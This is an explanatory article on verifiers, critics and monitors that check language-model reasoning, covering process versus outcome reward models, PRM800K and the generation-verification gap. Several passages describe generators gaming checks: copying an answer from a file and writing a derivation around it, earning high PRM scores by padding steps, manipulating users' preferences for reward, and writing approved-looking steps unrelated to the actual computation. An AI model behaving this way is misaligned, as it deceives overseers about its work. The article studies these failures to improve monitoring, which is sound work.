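# Monitoring and verifying the reasoning of language models with a second model

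## What does it mean for one model to check another's reasoning?

A second model can check a language model's reasoning by reading what the first model wrote as it worked through a problem. The second model may score, criticise or correct this work, or search it for misconduct. Developers use the results to choose among answers, train the first model and catch unwanted behaviour.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, the model draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical weights, which are first set by training the network to predict text from books, code and web pages. Given a sum, a model may output the result immediately or first write out intermediate steps, which are called its chain of thought.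 Each new token depends on the text before it, so the model can use earlier steps to work out later ones. Long chains of thought became the usual way for models to tackle mathematics and programming with OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025).

Much of the skill of such models comes from reinforcement learning. The generator, the model that does the reasoning, produces several solutions to a problem, and each solution receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the generator's weights to make high-reward solutions more probable and low-reward solutions less probable. The algorithm uses no other measure of quality, so what the generator learns depends heavily on how the rewards are assigned.

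Take a problem for a ten-year-old. A baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells 5 bags of 8 rolls and divides the rest equally among 4 baskets. How many rolls go into each basket? A generator writes:

1. 6 × 12 = 72 rolls baked.
2. 5 × 8 = 40 rolls sold.
3. 72 − 40 = 36 rolls left.
4. 36 ÷ 4 = 8 rolls in each basket.

The third step is wrong because 72 − 40 is 32, and the fourth is wrong because 36 ÷ 4 is 9. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 8, is correct. Under outcome supervision, where the reward depends only on the final answer, this solution gets full reward, and training makes all four lines more probable, including the incorrect subtraction. In other solutions, the same subtraction will usually lead to a wrong answer and reduce the reward, so the effects may cancel out over training. The problem also occurs outside toy examples. In *Hard2Verify*, a collection of competition proofs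 that human experts graded step by step, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat it as established that language models can reach correct answers through incorrect steps.

### Verifiers, critics and monitors

A supervisor model is any second model that reads the generator's reasoning. It is usually a language model itself and can do three jobs.

A verifier reads the problem and the solution and judges whether the solution is correct, returning either a yes or no or a number between 0 and 1. It may judge the solution as a whole or, like a process reward model, each step separately. A critic reads the same text and returns a written explanation of where the mistake is, what is wrong with it and perhaps how to repair it. A monitor looks for misconduct or bad intent. It reads the chain of thought, often together with a record of what the generator did (commands it ran, files it opened), and returns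 a flag or a degree of suspicion. How much a monitor can achieve depends on monitorability, which is how well anyone could predict the generator's behaviour from what the monitor can observe.

In practice, one model may do two of these jobs at once. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides verifiers into discriminative ones, which turn a problem and its solution directly into a numerical score, and generative ones, which write a critique that contains or leads to the score.

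Checkers that work as intended would report the following for the baker's problem. The answer checker in the first row is a line of code that compares two numbers, not a model.

| Checker | What it reads | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | The final answer and an answer key | Correct: 8 matches 8 |
| Step verifier | The problem and every step | Steps 1 and 2 correct, steps 3 and 4 incorrect; first error at step 3 |
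| Critic | The problem and every step | "72 − 40 is 32, not 36, and 36 ÷ 4 is 9, not 8. The errors cancel, so the answer is right but the working does not support it." |
| Monitor | The problem, every step and any recorded actions | No sign of misconduct |

The step verifier's report depends on a convention for judging steps that follow from an earlier mistake. Suppose that step 4 had read 36 ÷ 4 = 9, where the division is correct but uses a wrong number from an earlier step. The graders that Pandit and colleagues employed would mark the step incorrect, because they counted any step that derives from an earlier mistake as wrong. A schoolteacher who allows for an error carried forward would accept it. Two careful people can therefore label the same step differently while agreeing on the arithmetic, and a verifier learns whichever convention its training labels follow.

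The monitor is right to report nothing, because a careless subtraction is not misconduct. But suppose the chain of thought had contained one more line between steps 3 and 4: "The answer file in this folder lists 8, so the last step should come out at 8." The calculations and the verdicts on them would not change, but the monitor should now raise a flag, because the generator copied its answer and wrote a derivation around it. If the file had held a complete and flawless solution and the generator had copied that, the verifier and the critic would have found nothing wrong, but the monitor should still raise a flag.

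### Learned and exact verifiers

The answer checker is one of a class of verifiers that apply a fixed rule. Another is the unit test, which runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A proof checker, such as Lean, reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every line follows by the rules of logic. These verifiers are exact in that they return the same verdict every time and fluent wording does not affect it.

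However, they are exact only about what they test. Answer matching passes the baker's solution despite its bad subtraction. A program that should return the larger of two numbers, but always returns the second, passes a test with the inputs 3 and 5. A proof checker would catch the bad subtraction, but somebody has to translate the problem and the argument into the formal language, and the software cannot check whether the translation expresses what was meant. Liu and colleagues add that exact answer checkers need problems with known solutions, and that most of them give only a single pass or fail at the end of a solution, which provides little guidance on the steps in between.

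Preparation can make a task easier to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that checking an answer to a competition problem is trivial with the answer key, and that test cases with ample coverage save a reader from going through code. In both cases, someone does the work once, beforehand, so that each later check takes little effort.

A learned verifier is a network that training has fitted to examples of judged solutions. It needs no answer key when it meets a new problem, which is its great attraction. For a verifier that scores whole solutions, Liu and colleagues give the usual training rule. The network outputs a score *r* between 0 and 1, the label *y* is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and training reduces the average of the loss

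−[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)].

If the label comes from the final answer alone, the network is an outcome reward model, and the baker's solution enters its training data with *y* = 1. A score of 0.9 then gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.2 gives about 1.61, so this example trains the verifier to give a high score to a solution whose working deserves a low one. The verifier may still learn to score such solutions low, because most bad subtractions in its data come with wrong answers, but every solution that reaches the right answer by luck trains it to do the opposite.

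Learned verifiers also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of them, especially discriminative ones, generalise poorly, and that their performance can drop significantly when the subject, difficulty or even just the format of the reasoning changes. An answer key doesn't have this weakness, so there is a good case for using one where it exists, at least to check the answer.

### Why checking might be easier than solving

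Using one fallible model to check another makes most sense if checking reasoning is easier than producing it. The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at judging solutions than at producing them, and much of the hope for supervisor models depends on this gap.

Countdown, a number puzzle named after a British television game, clearly shows that an answer can be much harder to find than to check. The player receives six numbers and has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number at most once. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) gives the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425. One solution is 10 × 50 = 500, then 500 − 75 = 425. Finding it takes a search, but checking it takes only a multiplication, a subtraction and a glance at the list. There are 6! ways to order six numbers,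 42 ways to bracket them and 4⁵ ways to choose the five operations, which makes 30,965,760 constructions, including duplicates and invalid ones. A good player skips nearly all of them but still runs into dead ends. The worked solution in the paper, for example, starts with 6 × 75 = 450 and has to backtrack. Even with four numbers, all of which the player must use, *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts 1,152 search paths (24 possible first moves, 12 second moves and 4 last ones).

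*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who has a verifier also has a generator, because one can propose candidates and test each until one passes. The difference is how much computation the search takes. Whether a clever method can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question, which remains open. In *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging*, Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan (2025) claim that the numbers game Countdown is NP-complete. This would mean that its solutions are quick to check, and that a method that always found them quickly could also be used to solve a vast number of other problems for which no fast method is known. Solutions to Countdown are clearly quick to check. However, the argument for hardness in the August 2025 version builds its difficult puzzles from powers of the number *e*, while the game requires whole numbers, so it does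 not settle whether the game as people play it is NP-complete.

Some evidence suggests that trained models can show the same asymmetry between checking and finding. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to its start. A proposed route is easy to check, but a valid one can be very hard to find. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes verifiers built on Pythia-1B, a small open language model, and trained on pairs of routes of which only one was valid. Some of these verifiers could still write out routes, and they learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones without learning to produce valid ones.

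Many tasks are not easier to check than to solve. Wei's examples include the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as long to check as to work out, and an essay, whose claims may take longer to check than to write. The baker's problem is like the sum. Calculating 72 − 40 requires no search, and a verifier checks the step by doing the same subtraction again. This second attempt helps only to the extent that the verifier's errors differ from the generator's.

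How verification compares in difficulty with generation also depends on the number of acceptable answers, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains. If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can solve it can also verify a candidate by comparing it with their own solution. If it has many, a generator needs to produce only one of them, while a verifier must judge any candidate it is given, including those that are only slightly wrong. Models are sometimes better at generating answers than at verifying them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) calls easier verification the typical finding, but cites work in which language models were better at writing test oracles (statements of what a program should output) than at telling which oracles were correct. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which studies the gap between generation and verification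 for factual knowledge, also cites work in which generation appears to outpace verification. That work tested a different class of task, and the reversed gap there may not have the same mechanism as the gap for facts. A gap measured on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about the gap on another.

Long arguments are the most important case in which it is doubtful that verification is easier than generation. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes generation as finding a consistent chain of deductions and verification as only checking an existing one, which would make verification easier. Pandit and colleagues found some support for this when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded their own competition proofs. Each model consistently agreed with human experts on a larger share of steps than it had got right. This support is limited, because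 a verifier could match the generator's score without checking anything. If it marked every step correct, it would agree with the experts on exactly the steps that are correct.

In one proof from the same collection, Claude Sonnet 4 took a number α that is not an even integer and wrote it as a whole number *m* plus a remainder β. It treated the case where *m* is odd and β is at least 2/3. The human graders objected that it ignored the case where *m* is even and β lies between 0 and 1/3. The verifier, ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS-36B, passed the step. The proof would fail even if its work on the first case were flawless, because it omits the second. To notice the omission, a verifier has to work out for itself which cases exist, which is part of solving the problem.

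## Does judging each step work better than judging the answer?

A learned verifier needs labelled solutions, and the easiest label to collect is whether the final answer matches the key. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used only that label. They commissioned GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They trained a generator from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on human-written solutions, sampled 100 new solutions to each training problem and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second network, the verifier, to predict those marks. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions, the verifier scored them, and the researchers took the highest-scoring one as the answer, a procedure known as best-of-N.

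With the verifier's help, a generator with 6 billion weights solved slightly more problems than a 175-billion-weight generator that answered once. The verifier therefore improved results about as much as a thirtyfold increase in the generator's size.

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier to give a score after every token, and the target for every score was whether the solution's final answer was correct. This worked better than giving a single score at the end. They suggest that it pushed the network to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising answers. A score halfway through a solution therefore estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct.

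Accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions up to 400 and then fell. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues inferred from this that their verifiers may often have relied on coarse cues.

### Similar answers, fewer reasoning errors

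A year later, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) tested whether feedback on the steps would do better, using GSM8K and a model with 70 billion weights. It measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Human raters estimated the reasoning error from 200 solutions with correct answers for each system.

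| How the generator learned | How the system chose among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From its own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
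| From human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| From human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Majority voting takes the most common final answer. Learning from human-written solutions counts as process supervision, because people supplied every step. Learning from the model's own solutions that reached the right answer is outcome supervision. The first two rows of the table differ by about one percentage point in final-answer error, but outcome supervision led to far more faulty reasoning. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The outcome-trained generator gave the right answer, 12, after writing that there are "2 days in a day".

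The evidence for training the verifier on step labels is much weaker. With the same generator, reasoning error was 3.5% with the PRM and 4.4% with the ORM. But the raters often disagreed. If both had to object to a step, the error was 0.5% with the PRM and 0.6% with the ORM; if one objection was enough, it was 6.5% and 8.3%. The difference between the PRM and the ORM could easily be noise.

The outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) apparently learned to check steps without any step labels. Its predictions matched human step labels on 85% of steps, but matched labels based on the final answer on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to recognise a correct step more easily than it can learn to work out the answer internally. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

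Their PRM started from the ORM's weights and then learned from human labels on only 1,560 solutions. The experiment therefore tested only what a small number of step labels adds to an ORM.

### 800,000 labels on single steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. The problems came from MATH, a collection of secondary-school competition problems. The generator was a version of GPT-4 that had not been through reinforcement learning. The team trained it to write one step per line, then kept it fixed instead of using a verifier's scores to improve it. They judged each verifier only by best-of-N, which measures how often the solution it ranked first had the right final answer.

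Human labellers read the solutions line by line. They marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable and moved the solution forward, and negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. They marked ambiguous steps neutral, such as a valid step that made no progress. The researchers showed them the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route. Each labeller first labelled 30 test questions, and only those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time joined the main phase.

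The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get that many problems, the team moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set and kept the remaining 500 for testing.

Labellers stopped at the first negative step. In the baker's solution, a labeller would accept 6 × 12 = 72 and 5 × 8 = 40, mark 72 − 40 = 36 negative and never reach the division. This avoids the dispute over errors carried forward. It also simplifies the comparison with outcome supervision, because both kinds of label show whether a solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

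The ORM learned in the same way as Cobbe's verifier, with one target for every token, and its score at the last token counted as the score of the solution. The PRM made a prediction only at the end of each step, and training raised the probability it gave to the human label. For the simpler case of two labels, correct and incorrect, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, write the loss for one solution as

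−(1/*T′*) Σ [*z*ₜ log *r*ₜ + (1 − *z*ₜ) log(1 − *r*ₜ)], summed over *t* = 1, …, *T′*.

Here *r*ₜ is the score of step *t*, and *z*ₜ is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if not. *T′* is the position of the first incorrect step, or of the last step if there is no error. The steps in the baker's solution are labeled 1, 1 and 0. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of about 0.14, while a score of 0.9 on all three steps gives about 0.84. This solution therefore trains a PRM to give the incorrect subtraction a low score, even though it trains an ORM to give the whole solution a high score.

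### Turning step scores into one score

To rank whole solutions, a PRM's step scores have to become a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them:

score = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ.

Because the labels stop at the first error, each *r*ₜ estimates the probability that step *t* is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. The product of these values is the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct.

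Suppose one solution has twelve steps that each score 0.95, and another has four steps that each score 0.90. Multiplying the step scores gives 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54 for the first and 0.90⁴ ≈ 0.66 for the second, so this rule picks the shorter solution even though each of its steps scores lower. Using the lowest step score instead gives 0.95 and 0.90, which picks the longer solution.

If the step scores are accurate probabilities, multiplying them is the better rule, because a twelve-step solution has more chances to go wrong than a four-step one. But if a verifier gives even correct, ordinary steps only 0.95, the product penalises careful, detailed solutions for their length. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias of this kind.

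How the step scores were combined hardly mattered. With neutral steps counted as positive, the product rule solved 78.2% of the 500 test problems and the minimum rule 77.6%, a difference of three problems. With neutral steps counted as negative, the minimum rule solved two more problems than the product rule. Lee and colleagues also found only marginal differences between the product, the minimum, the average and the score of the last step. One very low step score gives a solution a low overall score under both the product and the minimum, which probably explains why they so often agree.

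### What the large verifiers achieved

The 78.2% comes from choosing among 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems. In the conference version of the paper, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) report 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting on the same solutions. The PRM's lead grew with the number of candidates. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly with more candidates, as it had for Cobbe's verifier, while the PRM's did not.

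GPT-4's training text probably included some MATH problems, since people discuss them online. The team therefore also tested the verifiers on exams that appeared after that text was compiled: American Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which secondary-school students take for university credit, and the AMC mathematics competitions. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
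|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam. The ORM did worse than majority voting, which needs no verifier, on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead over majority voting came entirely from the AMC. The samples are small, however. In AP Physics, for example, the PRM beat majority voting by two questions.

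### A comparison on equal data

These results do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two verifiers were trained on very different data. The ORM's training set had 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, making it more than ten times as large as the PRM's. The PRM's solutions were hand-picked, and only about 14% of them ended in the right answer. An ORM trained on a set with so few correct answers would have been a poor baseline, so the team gave each verifier the data that suited it best. The ORM's labels also counted solutions as correct when they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which the PRM's labels did not.

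Removing these differences with human labellers would have cost too much, so the large PRM took their place. The team trained small verifiers, built on models with about 200 times less pretraining computation, on identical sets of solutions from a small generator. Only the labels differed:

- In the first version, the large PRM labelled each step up to the first one that it considered wrong.
- In the second, the large PRM gave one label to the whole solution, which counted as correct only if every step passed.
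- In the third, a program compared the final answer with the key.

Verifiers trained on step labels chose the right answer from 500 candidates significantly more often than those trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM or on final-answer checks, whether the training set had one solution per problem or 200. Whole-solution labels also worked better than final-answer checks.

The first two versions are the most informative to compare. Both used the same judge and the same solutions, so the advantage must come from knowing where the first error is. The third version shows the additional damage from correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, though Lightman and colleagues think MATH exaggerates this damage.

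The experiment equalised the number of solutions but not the cost of labelling them. A program can check a million final answers for almost nothing, while human step labels are expensive. This may explain why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference between the two verifiers. Their PRM had only a small amount of process supervision, which in the small-scale results performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

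Knowing where an error occurs helps a lot because most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake somewhere. Labeling another solution wrong therefore gives an outcome reward model (ORM) little information, and it has to compare many solutions to find out which steps were wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that, in a simplified model, learning from outcomes takes about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples as learning from step labels, where *n* is the number of steps in a solution. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

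*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a theorem that seems to point the other way. Outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The paper's method looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals. If similar steps recur in different combinations, the method can work out each step's value from the totals, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from receipts that list the items but show only the total. The data must also include the kinds of step that the generator will take after training.

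The two results are compatible, because the theorem allows a polynomial factor and 6.7 for 20 steps is well within that. The difference still matters a great deal to anyone paying for data. The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards. A final-answer check violates this assumption in the baker's problem, where the solution loses no reward for its two wrong steps.

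### Choosing which solutions to label

Labelling solutions with obvious mistakes wastes labellers' time, since the PRM already scores those solutions low. Lightman and colleagues therefore used a form of active learning, showing their labellers mostly "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly but ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must be mistaken about at least one step in such a solution, so the labels correct an error that it actually makes.

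The team measured the benefit in the small-scale setting, again using the large PRM in place of human labellers. A small selector model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and the other 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether their answers were right or wrong. The team compared the slopes of the fitted trend lines and estimated that this method made labelling about 2.6 times more efficient than random selection.

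That figure comes from a simulation with small models, and the gain appeared to shrink when the selector picked 200 of the 1,000 available solutions. Retraining the selector along the way, as the team had done with the PRM while collecting PRM800K, made the process unstable and brought no improvement. The method also needs an answer key to identify wrong answers, so it can't be applied directly to problems without one. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, ActPRM, that selects by uncertainty instead and asks human annotators only when the automatic signals are inconclusive.

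### Later comparisons

Later work has not always found that step labels improve the choice of answers. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM from Alibaba's Qwen family on PRM800K and used it to choose among eight solutions from a Qwen generator. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the PRM picked the right answer 64.9% of the time, while majority voting was right 66.2% of the time. This may be partly because the generator was strong, scoring 87.1% on MATH by majority vote, because the labels described a different generator's solutions, and because the PRM had only eight candidates to choose from.

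The same PRM was good at finding errors, though. It scored 56.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test in which a verifier must identify the first wrong step in a solution or say that there isn't one. PRMs trained on larger sets of labels, inferred automatically from whether sampled continuations reached the right answer, scored about 40.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a flaw in using best-of-N to test step checking. Best-of-N counts a right answer reached by bad reasoning as a success, so a verifier that correctly rejects such a solution gains nothing and may score lower. Lightman's main results come from this test, so they show that step labels help select right answers, but they measure the ability to find errors only indirectly.

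The advantage of step labels also depends on their quality and on the subject. Lee and colleagues trained ORMs and PRMs under the same conditions. In mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels, PRMs that output a score directly beat the corresponding ORMs. Across 14 subjects, including law and medicine, a language model supplied the step labels, and these two types of verifier performed about equally. The most robust verifier was an ORM that wrote an assessment before giving a single verdict on the solution.

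Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the automatic labels and partly to long chains of thought. The verifier can be wrong about each step it scores, so more steps mean more chances for error. A generator may also make a mistake and then correct it, but a PRM that stops at the first error will still reject the solution. Self-correction is common in models trained to reason at length, so the first-error rule works less well for them than it did for the 2023 generator.

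Recent work has also made the two kinds of verifier less distinct. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a verifier that reasons in text before it judges a solution. Training rewards the verifier only for a correct final verdict, but the verifier also gets better at checking individual steps. This extends the finding by Uesato and colleagues that an ORM can learn to judge steps without step labels.

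### Is step feedback safer?

Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" than outcome supervision because it rewards reasoning that humans endorse, rather than whatever leads to a good result. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), likewise says that the method directly trains the model to produce a human-endorsed chain of thought. An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up to make a system safer. Lightman and colleagues report a negative one, since the method they consider safer also performed better.

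The study trained verifiers and left the generator unchanged, so it could not show how step rewards affect a generator's reasoning. A LessWrong forum post with the same title as the announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, objects that the experiments are about capabilities and bear on safety only by analogy.

Uesato and colleagues did train generators, and their results support part of the claim. Generators trained only on final answers made more wrong steps in problems they answered correctly than generators trained on human-written solutions. But reinforcement learning produced about as few reasoning errors with ORM scores as with PRM scores, so explicit step labels were not necessary. Mistakes in school arithmetic are also poor evidence about deception or manipulation.

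The more ambitious safety argument is that judging each step could discourage tampering, where a system earns reward by corrupting the feedback it receives. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction, which might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rated each action on its own merits, a later change in their preferences would not affect the reward for the earlier action, and training would not favour manipulation. This only works if the raters ignore results and can recognise harmful actions. Uesato and colleagues say that the argument still needs empirical support, and that mathematics is a poor place to test it because bad reasoning there usually leads to bad answers, whereas in other domains bad behaviour may produce excellent ratings.

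Written reasoning may not match the computation inside the network. Step rewards are based only on the text, so a generator could learn to write steps that people approve of while reaching its answer in some other way.

Finally, a verifier can accept a step that is wrong. In one of Lightman's examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The generator counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one per colour, and answered 1/6, and the PRM accepted the faulty step. Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour that Alice moved, and he can return either, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

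A generator trained on that PRM's scores would have been rewarded for the mistake. A generator can also learn to exploit such weaknesses systematically during training. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites evidence that a solution can earn high PRM scores by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a reward based on a trustworthy check of the final answer is much harder to exploit. Replacing that check with a PRM could therefore make training less safe on problems with a reliable answer key.

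## Why is data on checking scarcer than ordinary text?

A language model can learn from a page of text as it stands, because it learns by predicting each next token and the correct token is already on the page. To learn to check mathematics, a verifier needs each line labeled as correct or incorrect. Pages of mathematics rarely include these labels, so someone has to add them.

Lightman and colleagues trained their models on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, but their PRM800K dataset has only about 800,000 human labels for solution steps. Even if the average labelled step were 50 tokens long, the labelled solutions would total 40 million tokens, less than 3% of the mathematical text.

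Demonstrations of checking and reliable labels for particular steps are both scarce. In a demonstration, someone reviews a piece of work, notices a mistake and fixes it. A model can learn the habit of checking from such passages, but a verifier learns what counts as correct from labels, which mark whether each step is right.

### Missing thoughts and deleted mistakes

Published text mostly gives people's conclusions and leaves out how they reached them. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TOW*, attribute part of this to reporting bias, writers' tendency to omit connections that seem trivial. In their example, Bruce Lee meets a film director for lunch at noon, the lunch lasts two hours, no flight leaves after 2 pm, and he misses an event in Hong Kong. The passage doesn't state that noon plus two hours is 2 pm. Readers do this addition without noticing, but a model that trains on the passage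 gets only the result. Checks are especially easy to leave out because a check that finds nothing wrong doesn't change the finished text.

Training text also contains few passages in which a wrong step comes immediately before its correction. As Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Physics of Language Models*, this is because someone who spots an error while writing an article will remove the line. This problem is separate from the missing thoughts, since a proof may spell out every inference and still omit the three approaches that failed. Some mistakes do remain, such as in forum threads where a later post corrects an earlier one, but most writers publish only the corrected version.

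### What a labelled example needs

Each example used to train a step verifier needs a problem, an attempted solution and a verdict on the steps. Textbooks have plenty of problems with correct solutions, but at least some of the attempts used for training must contain a mistake whose location somebody knows. The baker's solution from the first section, which contains a subtraction error, is useless for training until someone marks the third line as wrong.

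The data must also include enough examples of both flawed and flawless work. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model at Meta to judge the safety of its own text. The model gave the same verdict on everything it wrote unless they balanced the safe and unsafe examples.

Labelling also takes skill. Most adults could find the mistake in the baker's problem, but only someone with mathematical training would notice that a competition proof omits the case where a number is even. As generators take on harder problems, fewer people are qualified to label their solutions. Each label also takes longer, because finding a mistake in step 12 may require remembering step 3.

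Finally, labels remain correct but become less useful over time, because newer generators may no longer make the same kinds of mistakes. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, notes that each model has its own error patterns. PRM800K, for example, records the mistakes of one version of GPT-4, which may help explain its weak results with the newer Qwen generator. However, the evidence for this cause is weaker than for the others.

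### Paying authors to write down their thoughts

In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to buy written-out thinking through its Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI asked for long text-adventure stories in which a player types actions and a narrator, called the dungeon master, replies. At each step, the author would also write down what the narrator was thinking while composing the reply.

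In MIRI's published sample, a student at a magical academy hears a shout. The thoughts record that it comes from Morven, a fire mage who has just found a zombie, and that the student's roommate Lior recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. Lior then says he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire. MIRI hoped that a model trained on such stories would write similar thoughts before its own replies, so that people could read how it was planning a story and change the story by changing the thoughts.

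A complete run would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, most of them thoughts. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs, or $20 a step, and $1 million for a further 100 runs. It estimated that a skilled author would need two months to write one run, and that 100 runs would take about 20 author-years. From March 2023 it paid $10 a step for new runs.

Even the full 100 runs would have been a small dataset. Their 30 million words would have come to roughly 40 million tokens, or one hundred-thousandth of the 4 trillion tokens used to pretrain OLMo-2-7B, a small open model. Most of the text would also have shown planning rather than checking. Thoughts in which the narrator notices a dead end and backs up were optional.

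MIRI closed the project in May 2024. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute had hoped to build a new type of dataset and to attract someone who could run an organisation to produce it, but neither happened. The field had also changed, and a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might not be useful two years later. Money was not enough, because the project also needed someone who could quickly recruit and manage introspective writers.

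### What the shortage does to a small model

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) measured how much a lack of checking habits can hold a generator back. They compared two base models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Base models have finished pretraining but have had little or no further training. Both models learned a simple version of the number puzzle Countdown, with three or four starting numbers.

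The researchers gave both models the same reinforcement learning for 250 training steps. A program checked each answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, with a small bonus for correct formatting. Both models did poorly at first. After about 30 steps, Qwen's attempts became much longer and more accurate, and by the end it solved about 60% of the puzzles, compared with 30% for Llama.

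To explain the difference, Gandhi and colleagues counted four habits in the models' writing: checking a result (verification), abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama even before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs in some successful attempts, so a model that never checks its work is never rewarded for checking. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion weights, still rarely backtracked.

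To supply the missing habits, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that showed particular combinations of them, then fine-tuned the small models on 1,000 solutions per combination before reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded the original Qwen. Training on solutions padded to the same length with meaningless placeholder text left accuracy at around 30–35%, so longer responses alone could not explain the improvement.

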